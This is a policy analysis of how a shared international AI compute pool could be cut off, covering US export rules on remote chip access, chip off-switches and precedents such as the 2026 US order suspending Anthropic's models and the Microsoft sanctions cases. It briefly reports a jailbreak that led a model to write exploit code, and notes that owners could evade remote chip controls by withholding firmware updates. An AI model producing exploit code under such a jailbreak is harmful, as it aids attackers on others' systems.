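The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The embargoed countries, which the regulations call Country Group D:5, include China, Russia and Iran.

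"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the regulations' measure of how fast a chip can calculate. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length makes the different speeds comparable. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Dividing the threshold by this figure gives

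12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

With the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, a customer reaches the threshold at around 330 chips.

This is a low limit for anyone working at the frontier. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be about 45 times the limit, and a user of EuroHPC's Jupiter would reach it with about 3 per cent of the machine. But it still leaves room for serious work. At the speed the MIRI draft's thresholds assume, 760 H100s could complete 10^24 operations, the most the draft would ever allow, in about 15 days.

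The drafters closed several ways around the limit, including dividing a customer's compute among several sites. The threshold applies to "linked data centers" as a whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, describes these as facilities connected so that they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. A pool spread over several countries would fit this description well.

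Buying servers with little American content does not avoid US export controls. These normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up less than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. The new rule has no such exemption, so a covered American chip in a European server stays under control however small its share of the server's value.

The control also applies after chips are delivered. In US export law, a change in who uses an item, or for what, can count as a transfer even if the item never moves. An operator that bought chips for permitted customers therefore needs a licence before it gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, whether or not the operator took part in the original sale. Data centres already providing that much access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", even if their rental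 contracts have years left to run.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will judge licence applications case by case, so the licence requirement is not a ban. The requirement also exempts commercial recommender systems, which select what online shops and social media show their users. American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing framework, which the Trump administration declined to enforce four months later and has now formally rescinded. In January 2026 BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of denial for sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review on certain conditions. A government that joined a pool for 20 years would have to expect more such changes.

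### A neutral host with a Chinese member

Suppose that ten states, one of them China, build a pool of 20,000 H100s in Switzerland and divide it equally. Not every shipment of advanced chips to Switzerland needs a licence. But China's 2,000 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 32 million, more than two and a half times the threshold.

If Chinese companies use that share, the rule clearly applies. The seller can't claim ignorance, because China's membership is public. The rule covers all chips destined for the data centre, including those that serve other customers, so the nine other members would also need American permission for their new hardware. If China joined years after the others, the operator would need a licence before it could give China its share.

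It is unclear whether the rule applies if the user is a Chinese ministry. The rule's summary refers to "companies" based in the listed countries, but its description of the new control refers to an "entity" based there, which may well include a ministry. Law firms' accounts differ in the same way. Morrison Foerster uses "companies" and Wiley Rein uses "entity".

An international organisation in Geneva would seem to fall outside the rule as a customer, since it has its headquarters in Switzerland and no parent company. The pool could still be caught, because the rule covers indirect as well as direct access, and a Chinese ministry would probably pass some of its compute on to Chinese companies.

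China could not get around the problem by having a Chinese firm in Switzerland supply the Swiss site with American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that entities headquartered in the listed countries need a licence for such chips even when they are located abroad.

The approval authority could not overrule the United States. It could apply for a licence and accept its conditions, which might include reports on what China was running. It could hold China to about 760 H100s, or serve it from a separate, unlinked site with Chinese chips, although Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have few to export. It could also defy the rule. The chips already in Switzerland would keep working, but Washington could block their replacements, and the control extends to associated software. The nine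 other members would lose least by limiting China's share. They would then be cutting off a partner because of an American threat, as SWIFT did in 2018.

Switzerland would come under pressure as well. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures including import restrictions and new licence requirements. Singapore would be a worse choice of host. Because of the risk of diversion, chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the customers are, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. An international pool in Singapore would therefore need a licence that an American cloud company there might not need. The Secretary of Commerce can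 add other countries to this list after consulting colleagues.

The rule is aimed at a rival's AI industry, so it is weak evidence that Washington would use its chips to punish a small member over an unrelated dispute. But it does show that the legal mechanism exists and works quickly. The government would only have to add another country to Group D:5 to apply the rule to it. Hardly any other member of a pool could retaliate as China did in 2025, when the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies. China restricted its exports of rare earths, partly in response, and Tan recounts that both sides then suspended their measures for a year.

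### Remote off-switches

An off-switch built into the chips would let whoever controls it shut them down from anywhere. In one design, each chip runs until it receives a signed order to stop. In another, each chip stops unless it regularly receives a new permission signed with a secret key. With the second design, whoever holds the key can cut off a member by simply not issuing new permissions. The member's chips would then stop when their current permissions expire, which would take at most a day if each permission lasts a day.

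The technology for controlling chips remotely is not ready. Scher and colleagues say remote attestation, by which a chip would prove to a distant inspector what it is doing, is at an early stage. They expect that owners could get around such controls if nobody knew where the chips were, for instance by not updating the firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise says authorities need to know where a chip is to inspect it or shut it down, and suggests tracking shipments and building location checks into the hardware. A state could perhaps refuse a firmware update that installs an off switch if it keeps its chips at home, but if its share is in another country, it depends on the operator there to refuse the update.

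Who may use the switch matters more than how it works. Safety is a reason to let a few members use it, because a dangerous AI system might leave no time to persuade a majority. If a cut-off required consensus, one reliable ally could protect a state by refusing to agree. But if the pool's charter let any 30 per cent of members shut the compute down, a state would be safe only if more than 70 per cent refused to take part. In a pool of 90 states, the 27 members of the European Union, which already adopt sanctions together, could cut off a state on their own. If votes were proportional to compute, the United States could do so alone, since Abecassis and colleagues estimate that it has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute.

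The charter could make the minority's switch all-or-nothing. Six of the 20 members could then turn off the whole pool, but they would lose their own compute too, which would give them a reason to turn it back on. This deterrent is weakest for members with plenty of compute outside the pool, because they would lose least from a shutdown. They could threaten to shut down the pool unless the others expelled a member.

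A switch that a minority could use against a single member would lack even that restraint, and a government worried about sanctions should refuse to join a pool with such a switch. The approval authority could prevent a shutdown only if the chips also required its signature. Chips that require several signatures are one possible safeguard.

### What reviewers learn about a member's work

The code and data that developers must disclose under the MIRI draft would help a government choose which job to stop, and when. The draft provides some protection against leaks, such as logging access to the data and having staff read it in person at the secure site, but the reviewers would still know which laboratory was building what and how far along it was.

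An operator would learn more from the daily running of a pool. It can see which jobs a member runs every hour, moves to the front of the queue, or restarts within minutes of a failure. Without reading any data, it could infer that the member can do without its translation service for a week but not without the model that reads its hospitals' scans. An authority that wanted a concession could then delay only that model by raising a technical query. The member would suspect the motive but find it hard to prove.

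Commercial clouds already offer this kind of view. Tan notes that providers generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, though they technically can, and that American surveillance law lets the government collect information on foreigners abroad from US cloud companies. He thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries. He also lists the intelligence Washington might gain as one argument for leaving Chinese companies' access open. A government can therefore have a reason to keep serving a rival for years while it learns which services the rival depends on.

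Precise denial would harm fewer people. A pool could cut off a weapons laboratory and still serve hospitals, much as the American sanctions of 2018 allowed some humanitarian payments to Iran. But a narrow measure also provokes less protest and has fewer drawbacks for the government imposing it, so governments would probably use it more readily. The November 2026 rule already depends partly on the type of work, because it exempts recommender systems. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customers are doing as well as who owns them.

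### Jurisdiction and institutions at each point

The four control points meet Farrell and Newman's two conditions, jurisdiction and capable domestic institutions, to very different degrees.

| Control point | Who has jurisdiction | Institutions able to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or delay of jobs | Whoever the treaty names; in the MIRI draft, the United States and China, each able to refuse alone | None until a treaty creates the inspectors |
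| Orders to the operator | The host state | Sanctions and emergency laws, which vary from host to host |
| Conditions on chips | The United States, for covered chips anywhere in the world | BIS, which has controlled advanced AI chips since 2022 and remote access to them since November 2026 |
| Remote off-switch | The members who may vote to use it, and the state that can give orders to whoever holds the keys | None yet, as the hardware is unfinished |

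The United States meets both conditions at the supplier's control point before any pool exists. Its power may also extend to the off-switch. If the company that designs the chips kept the keys, the United States could give that company orders, whatever the pool's charter said about voting. A host state has the clearest jurisdiction, but a country chosen for its neutrality may have little experience with sanctions and little wish to use them. In a pool of European states, however, the host would probably already apply EU sanctions every day.

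American control over remote access is hard to enforce. According to Tan, government auditors have found that BIS already struggles to enforce hardware controls, and customers can hide behind shell companies or divide a training run among several providers. A private company might escape notice this way for some time, but a state that had joined a pool by treaty could not, because its name and its share of the compute would be on record.

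## AI and cloud services that have already been cut off

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls against two new AI models, and within hours nobody in the world could use them. The models were an American company's commercial service, so the case involved inference and had no treaty or approval authority, but it is the largest cut-off from advanced AI so far. In two smaller cases from 2025, an Indian oil company and an official of an international court lost Microsoft services after governments sanctioned them. The motives in those two cases were closer to those behind the SWIFT disconnections.

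### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June and announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join them.

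The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also due to get access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that ENISA and NATO received Mythos 5 on 2 June, but Anthropic did not release that model until a week later. In early June, Digital Watch reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* that ENISA had been offered access but did not yet have working access because the EU still had to arrange safeguards. ENISA therefore lost access it had expected to get, but none of its existing services stopped.

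On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of approved cyber-defenders and Fable 5 to the general public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. By comparison, SWIFT had 11 days to disconnect the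 first Russian banks in 2022.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company would obey the directive but disagreed with it. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It called the flaw narrow, said other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and argued that recalling models for such flaws would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

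The jailbreak came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading.

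Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence, and this was a new use of that power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order broke with the department's earlier advice on cloud access, and that a bill to let it regulate such access was still before Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority, but lawsuits are slow and the order took effect the same evening.

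Farrell and Newman's second condition, domestic institutions able to exploit a hub, may therefore be easier to meet than the history of the early internet suggests. The United States had no law designed for recalling an AI model and used one written for other purposes. The decision also did not need wide agreement inside the government. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one. The State Department, which handles relations with allies, reviews export licence applications but did not have to approve this order.

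Access came back in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, and on 1 July, after 19 days, both models returned to service.

In the settlement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. Some of this built on existing cooperation, but the government probably learned more about unreleased models than it would have without the dispute. A state negotiating to rejoin a compute pool might likewise have to accept closer inspection of its work.

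The harm to users is hard to judge and was probably modest. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find internal tools that called the missing models and redirect them to others. The same two-week loss would have done much more harm to a hospital that had depended on one model for years and had no substitute.

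### "Trusted partners" at the G7

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked, mainly with Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One diplomat said the partners might be countries or companies.

Newsday (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. According to PMIndia (2026), Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, argued that democratic countries must have such models to protect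 their critical infrastructure.

The EU also raised the matter with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) observed that the EU now had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off, as well as with the company that made it.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred to "trusted partners", but only American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure regained Mythos 5 that day. Their foreign employees could use it too. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners.

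The EU kept asking for a firmer commitment. When Roberto Viola, its most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign a declaration on AI supply chains, his first request was guaranteed access to American chips and models. He left without even an informal promise (Reiners, 2026, *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*).

A trusted-partner scheme would work much like an approval authority run by one government. It might serve close allies well, since they would know their status before the next emergency. But unless partners had a way to appeal, Washington could remove a country from the list as easily as it had added it, and every partner would have a reason to avoid quarrels with Washington.

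### The argument over a "kill switch"

Within hours, many European politicians concluded that the United States had shown it could turn off their AI. The French MP Philippe Latombe called the order a clear case of a "kill switch", and most of the likely candidates for the French presidency, from left to right, drew similar conclusions about dependence. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) defines a kill switch as the immediate, controlled and remote suspension of a system, and the order fits that definition. The Council also described the measure as deliberately aimed at foreigners and as an extension of American efforts to contain Chinese AI.

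Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, makes the most careful case against reading the episode as an attack on Europe. According to the press reports he draws on, the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily from all users, including Americans. When it moved to compel the company, it had no obvious legal power to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The main emergency-powers law requires a declared national emergency and a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is designed to make companies produce things, and no agency can recall software as the Food and Drug Administration can recall a medicine. Export controls were available immediately, but they distinguish between Americans and foreigners. Christakis concludes that the government's restriction distinguished by nationality because export controls do, and he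 points out that Americans lost the models too.

This explains the order of 12 June better than it explains the partial return of access, because by then the department could choose whom to exempt and chose organisations in the United States. That choice suggests that foreigners wait longer when a government has to ration access, whatever its reason. It is not evidence that the department wanted to punish Europe, and the American organisations may have been the quickest to vet.

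Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, also thinks the fears are overblown. He describes the order as a kneejerk response to the alleged jailbreak, using the only tool at hand. He argues that Washington could coerce its allies without ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. He notes that in 2025 the administration relaxed controls on Nvidia chips for China because it feared losing the market to Huawei. Commercial interest does restrain governments, and a long cut-off of a large market would be expensive, but commercial interest did not prevent a 19-day shutdown of a leading company's best product over a flaw the company considered minor.

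Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, agrees that the order had domestic motives but is not reassured by this. In his view, the government did not seriously consider the effect on allies, who lost access as "mere collateral damage" of American policy. He doubts that economic interest will reliably restrain an administration that acts this quickly and with so little internal consultation. Reiners and Leicht differ mainly over whether Washington will weigh the consequences next time, rather than over what happened in June. The lack of an interagency review supports Leicht's doubts, although the fairly quick reversal is evidence for Reiners's view.

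On the evidence so far, the order was not meant to punish any state, so it is weak evidence of how often a government would cut off a country for political reasons. It does show that one government can withdraw an advanced AI service from the whole world in an evening. If Leicht's reading is right, the usual safeguard for a compute pool would also be weaker. A charter might forbid members to suspend one another for political reasons, but an order like this one would not break that rule, because the government giving it could truthfully say that it was acting for safety and not targeting anyone in particular.

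The US government still has this power. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate before releasing a model. In November the bureau issued its rule on remote access to chips. Access can also shrink without a government order, and a government has less to protest about if it never receives a service than if it loses one. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that in September Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute its new model, Mythos 5.1, to test before release, although similar American organisations received it.

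### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, over what he called the court's illegitimate actions against the United States and Israel. The United States does not belong to the court. In May, the Associated Press reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) that Khan had lost his email. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled his address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. His British bank accounts were also blocked.

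Microsoft told the Danish press in a statement that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It added, "At no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." Both sentences are consistent with the staff's account, since the court could have kept its service while one official lost his. Microsoft did not say in the statement who disconnected him.

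Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, later told a committee of British MPs that the decision had been the court's and "not Microsoft's". The Register's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reported that the company then apologised and asked Parliament to correct the record, but still maintained that the court had made the decisions about user access. The public record does not settle who made the decision.

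If Microsoft disconnected Khan, a supplier applied American sanctions inside an international organisation that the United States doesn't belong to. If the International Criminal Court did it, it removed its own prosecutor from its email system, presumably to keep the service for everyone else. A compute pool's approval authority that depended on American chips could face the same choice, and could drop one ministry or laboratory and describe the decision as its own. The sanctions have since spread to several of the court's judges. One of them, Nicolas Guillou, has no access to American digital services, according to the French AI and Digital Council.

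Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, tried to reassure European customers in a Brussels speech, promising that the company would contest any order to suspend its European cloud operations "using all legal avenues available", Fortune reported. The promise would help against an order to shut down a country's service, but it doesn't obviously cover sanctions on a named person, which are more likely. Microsoft could also obey an order while contesting it in court.

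Milward also reassured MPs that Microsoft's infrastructure in Britain was "not on wheels" and that its data centres would stay (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). That protects a country against losing the data centres, but Khan lost an account, which an operator can close wherever the servers are. The French AI and Digital Council makes the same point about American services hosted in France.

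### Nayara Energy and EU sanctions

The other Microsoft case involved Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and a few days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's services, including its employees' email. Neither India nor the United States had imposed sanctions on the company.

Nayara took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court. In a public statement on 28 July, Nayara said Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from products it had paid for. It said Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the EU sanctions, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July, about eight days after suspending them. The EU's sanctions on Nayara remained in force.

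This is the clearest parallel to SWIFT in 2018. The EU had no jurisdiction over a refinery in Gujarat, and India opposed the sanctions, but the supplier did enough business in Europe to worry about European law. The case also shows that the threat can come from outside the United States. A pool operator with contracts or staff in several jurisdictions could receive incompatible orders from them.

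Unlike Iran's banks in 2018, Nayara could turn to a court with power over its supplier, because Microsoft has a large business in India. The lawsuit may or may not have changed Microsoft's mind, but it gave the company a reason to recheck what European law required. A member of a compute pool would have no such court if the operator kept all its assets abroad and had immunity, as international organisations usually do.

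### How the three cut-offs compare

| Case | Who ordered the cut | Breadth | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department, for foreign nationals; Anthropic then disabled the models for everyone | Two models, all users worldwide | 19 days | Commerce withdrew its order after Anthropic improved its safeguards |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | US sanctions on Khan; who disconnected him is disputed | One official's account | Open-ended | Khan moved to a Swiss provider |
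| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, citing EU sanctions | One company's services | About eight days | Microsoft restored service after Nayara sued |

The broad cut-off followed a safety concern, while the narrow ones followed sanctions. If access to a compute pool followed the same pattern, political denial would probably start with named officials and companies, and a whole country would be more likely to lose access in a safety emergency. This is only a guess, since it rests on three cases. Adobe is a partial exception, because in October 2019 it told customers in Venezuela that it would close their accounts to comply with an American executive order against the government there. Later that month it obtained a US licence to keep serving them.

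Companies threatened with penalties also tend to do more than the order requires. Anthropic extended a ban on foreigners to Americans because it could not tell the two groups apart, and Microsoft applied European sanctions to an Indian customer until the customer objected. The operator of a shared compute pool would have similar reasons for caution.

Political denial would be easier with a pool than with Anthropic's service, because a pool's operator could stop serving one member without affecting the others. The June order put Washington under pressure at home because American users lost the models along with everyone else, and American customers and investors wanted them back. A government that demanded the cut-off of one pool member would face much less domestic pressure to reverse it.

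## How international technical bodies have answered demands to exclude a member

SWIFT and Anthropic cut off customers when a government with power over them insisted. Both are companies under national law, and an approval authority created by treaty might have more freedom to refuse. Since 2021, four international technical bodies have had to decide whether to exclude a country. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, refused to disable Russia's domains. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, took almost three years to end its cooperation with Russia. The fusion project ITER kept Russia as a member. EuroHPC dropped Switzerland from its board over a dispute unrelated to computing, and later took it back.

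### ICANN and Russia's internet domains

ICANN, a Californian non-profit, maintains the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .ru. The internet's root servers publish this list. To find a website ending in .ru, a computer may first query a root server to learn which machines hold the directory of .ru names, then query one of those machines for the site's numerical address. If ICANN removed .ru from the list, the websites would keep running, but computers elsewhere would soon be unable to find them by name.

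Four days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), wrote to ICANN asking it to remove .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф, and the Soviet-era .su, permanently or temporarily. He also asked ICANN to help revoke the security certificates of sites under those domains and to shut down four root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that Russian websites were spreading propaganda that had made atrocities possible. He was sending a separate request to RIPE NCC, which allocates numerical internet addresses in Europe and some neighbouring regions, to withdraw the addresses of all its Russian members.

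Within two days, ICANN refused Ukraine's request to pull Russian internet domains. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that the organisation had "no sanction-levying authority" and existed to make the internet work (Domain Incite, *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*). He also argued that unilateral changes would erode trust in the system (Neylon, 2022, *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains*). Curran (2022), in *ICANN Response*, told fellow network operators that RIPE NCC's board had answered the parallel request by pointing to its existing position on such disputes.

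Domain Incite thought the request arguably rested on a misunderstanding of ICANN's powers. That is true of the certificates, which other organisations issue. But ICANN does manage the list of top-level domains, so its refusal to remove .ru was a choice.

Russian domains kept working, but Russian customers lost some services. GoDaddy, Namecheap, IONOS and 101domain, which sell domain names, announced restrictions that Murphy (2022) describes as effectively commercial sanctions. He also reports that 36 technology-policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, backed a shared list of sanctioned domains and addresses that networks could choose to block. Some people close to ICANN were evidently willing to accept narrower sanctions if organizations other than ICANN applied them.

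ICANN could refuse Ukraine's request to remove .ru more easily than a compute pool could refuse to exclude a member. Ukraine had no authority over ICANN, and the United States, which had that authority, did not order the removal. Removing .ru would also have given Russia and its partners good reason to start a rival list of top-level domains, which would have damaged ICANN's service of maintaining a single list that everyone trusts. Excluding a member would not damage a compute pool's service in this way.

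### CERN and the agreements that ran out

Russia had observer status at CERN but was never a member state, and its institutes took part in experiments under a cooperation agreement. The governments on CERN's council suspended the observer status on 8 March 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024), but removing the institutes took much longer.

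CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave written notice at least six months before the renewal date. In a June 2022 resolution, CERN (2022) said that it intended to end the agreement when it expired and would keep monitoring events in Ukraine. It made the same declaration about Belarus. The council confirmed both decisions in December 2023, the last month in which CERN could give notice on Belarus's agreement, which expired on 27 June 2024. Cooperation with Russia ended on 30 November 2024, as CERN (2023) had announced. That was 33 months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, whereas SWIFT disconnected the first Russian banks after 16 days.

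CERN's council justified the break with Russia by saying that the organisation's values rested on scientific collaboration as a driver for peace, and that one country's aggression against another ran counter to them. It did not accuse Russian physicists of breaking any rule. CERN's director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, told Research Professional News in 2022 that the decision left "the door ajar" for future collaboration. The governments that wanted the break were the ones that ran CERN, so the organisation faced no outside demand.

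Hundreds of scientists at Russian institutes lost their place at CERN when it cut ties with those institutes, according to *CERN cuts ties with Russia, will expel hundreds of scientists by December*. The exclusion was based on institution rather than nationality, so a Russian physicist employed by an Italian university, for example, could continue. The experimental teams had already decided in spring 2023 to stop naming Russian institutes in the author lists of their papers. By cutting ties, CERN also gave up Russia's money and expertise.

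CERN made one large exception by keeping its link with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, which is based in Dubna, near Moscow, but is intergovernmental, with several member states. Physics Today calls the institute the focus of both hope and controversy. The exception suggests that a separate legal identity can protect an institution whose host country is unwelcome, although CERN may simply have wanted to keep one channel to Russian science open.

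CERN could exclude Russia without proving an offence or holding a hearing, because it only had to decline to renew their cooperation agreement. A compute pool that gave its members access under fixed-term agreements would have the same power, whatever its charter said about expulsion. CERN's long notice gave some protection, and a state with two years' warning could build or rent a good deal of compute before losing access to the pool.

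### Russia's seat at ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has a founding agreement with seven parties: Euratom (the EU's nuclear community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The agreement, printed with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), has no expulsion clause, and every other way of removing Russia needs Russia's consent.

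The ITER agreement on fusion research lets a party withdraw once the agreement has been in force for ten years, but it has no clause for expelling one. The parties could add such a clause by amendment, but the council would have to recommend it unanimously and every party would have to ratify it. The council also has a general power to do whatever is necessary for the project's purpose, but must use it unanimously. Russia sits on the council, so it could block both routes. All the parties together can terminate the agreement, but that would end the project. The general law of treaties allows the other parties to act together against one that seriously breaches the treaty itself, but it would be hard to present the invasion of Ukraine as a breach of an agreement on fusion research.

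Removing Russia from ITER would also be costly. According to project text in Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*, Europe pays almost half of the construction costs and the six other members share the rest equally. Russia's share is therefore about 9 per cent. Members pay partly in components they make at home, so if one left, the others would have to replace its money and find a new manufacturer for its parts. The agreement also discourages withdrawal, because a country that leaves still owes its contribution to construction.

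ITER is a less direct test than ICANN because its council seems never to have received a formal request to expel Russia. Governments that knew they would lose a vote on expulsion had little reason to request one.

Membership doesn't guarantee access to equipment or technology, because the agreement doesn't require any member to transfer them against its own export-control laws. The United States or the EU could therefore withhold a sensitive component or design from Russia and still comply. A disadvantaged member can ask for mediation, but it can go to arbitration only if the other side agrees. If a compute pool had the same clause, its members could withhold chips from a state that remained a full voting member.

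### Switzerland and EuroHPC

Russia, which had signed the ITER agreement itself, kept its place in the project after invading Ukraine, while Switzerland lost its place. Switzerland had taken part from 2014 to 2020 through Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for the project (ITER, 2025), so its access depended on its relations with the EU.

Much the same happened to Switzerland in EuroHPC, the European supercomputer programme. In May 2021 the Swiss government ended seven years of negotiations on an overarching agreement with the EU. In July the EU excluded Switzerland from Horizon Europe, its main research programme, until further notice, Swissinfo reported. The EU classed Switzerland as a "non-associated third country". According to the Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation's *Swiss participation in the EU Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2021), Swiss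 researchers could still join many projects with Swiss funding but could no longer lead them or compete for most individual grants.

The EU's delegation said that EU rules require an umbrella agreement before a country can be fully associated, according to SwissCommunity's *Swiss researchers fear isolation*. The Swiss Federal Council writes in *EU programmes* (2025) that Switzerland "was denied" this status after the wider talks reached deadlock. Both accounts can be true. The requirement existed, but the EU had a say in how soon a research agreement could follow, and it seems to have wanted the wider dispute settled first.

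Switzerland joined EuroHPC in 2019 but lost its seat on the governing board in 2021 because it lacked association. EuroHPC did not need to find fault with its conduct. Switzerland had been a valuable partner. Thomas Schulthess, director of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), recounts in SwissCore's *LUMI* that he planned to put about half of the Swiss money meant for EuroHPC into a new machine in Finland, and that other countries followed once Switzerland had joined the Finns. That machine, LUMI, became Europe's most powerful supercomputer.

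Switzerland kept its share of the LUMI supercomputer. A consortium of ten countries has the right to half of the machine's time, and the Swiss centre can use 5 per cent of the total. Switzerland was still a consortium member at the inauguration in June 2022 (CSCS, 2022), and the centre was offering time on the machine in October 2025, according to LUMI's *Call for resources open for Swiss researchers*.

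The other half of LUMI's time belongs to the EU, and the Swiss could apply for that as well. The EuroHPC regulation opens the EU's share of older machines to users from any country that was associated with the previous research programme, Horizon 2020. For machines acquired after 2020, the users' country must be associated with one of the newer programmes, unless the board makes an exception. Swiss researchers therefore kept access to the machine their country had helped to buy but lost their automatic right to use its successors. In a shared AI compute pool, a rule like this would gradually cut a country off from useful compute, because AI chips age quickly.

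The damage to Swiss science went beyond supercomputers and is hard to measure. After two years, EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, reported that it was receiving fewer invitations to European collaborations and that the first start-ups were moving away, according to EuroTech Universities' *Monitoring the non-association of Switzerland to Horizon Europe* (2023). It also complained of being excluded from projects the EU considered strategic, especially in quantum research. EPFL wanted the EU to readmit Switzerland, so its account should be treated with some caution.

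Switzerland regained access to EU research programmes by settling its larger dispute with the EU. According to SERI's *Status update* (2025), negotiators finished a broad package of agreements on 20 December 2024, and Swiss researchers could apply to almost all Horizon Europe calls from 1 January 2025. The two sides signed the research agreement on 10 November 2025, and Switzerland then became the 38th participating state of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's supercomputing programme. In December 2025 it regained access to Horizon's calls on AI and quantum technology, which had required a separate check by the European Commission. A few calls remain open only to the EU and its closest partners.

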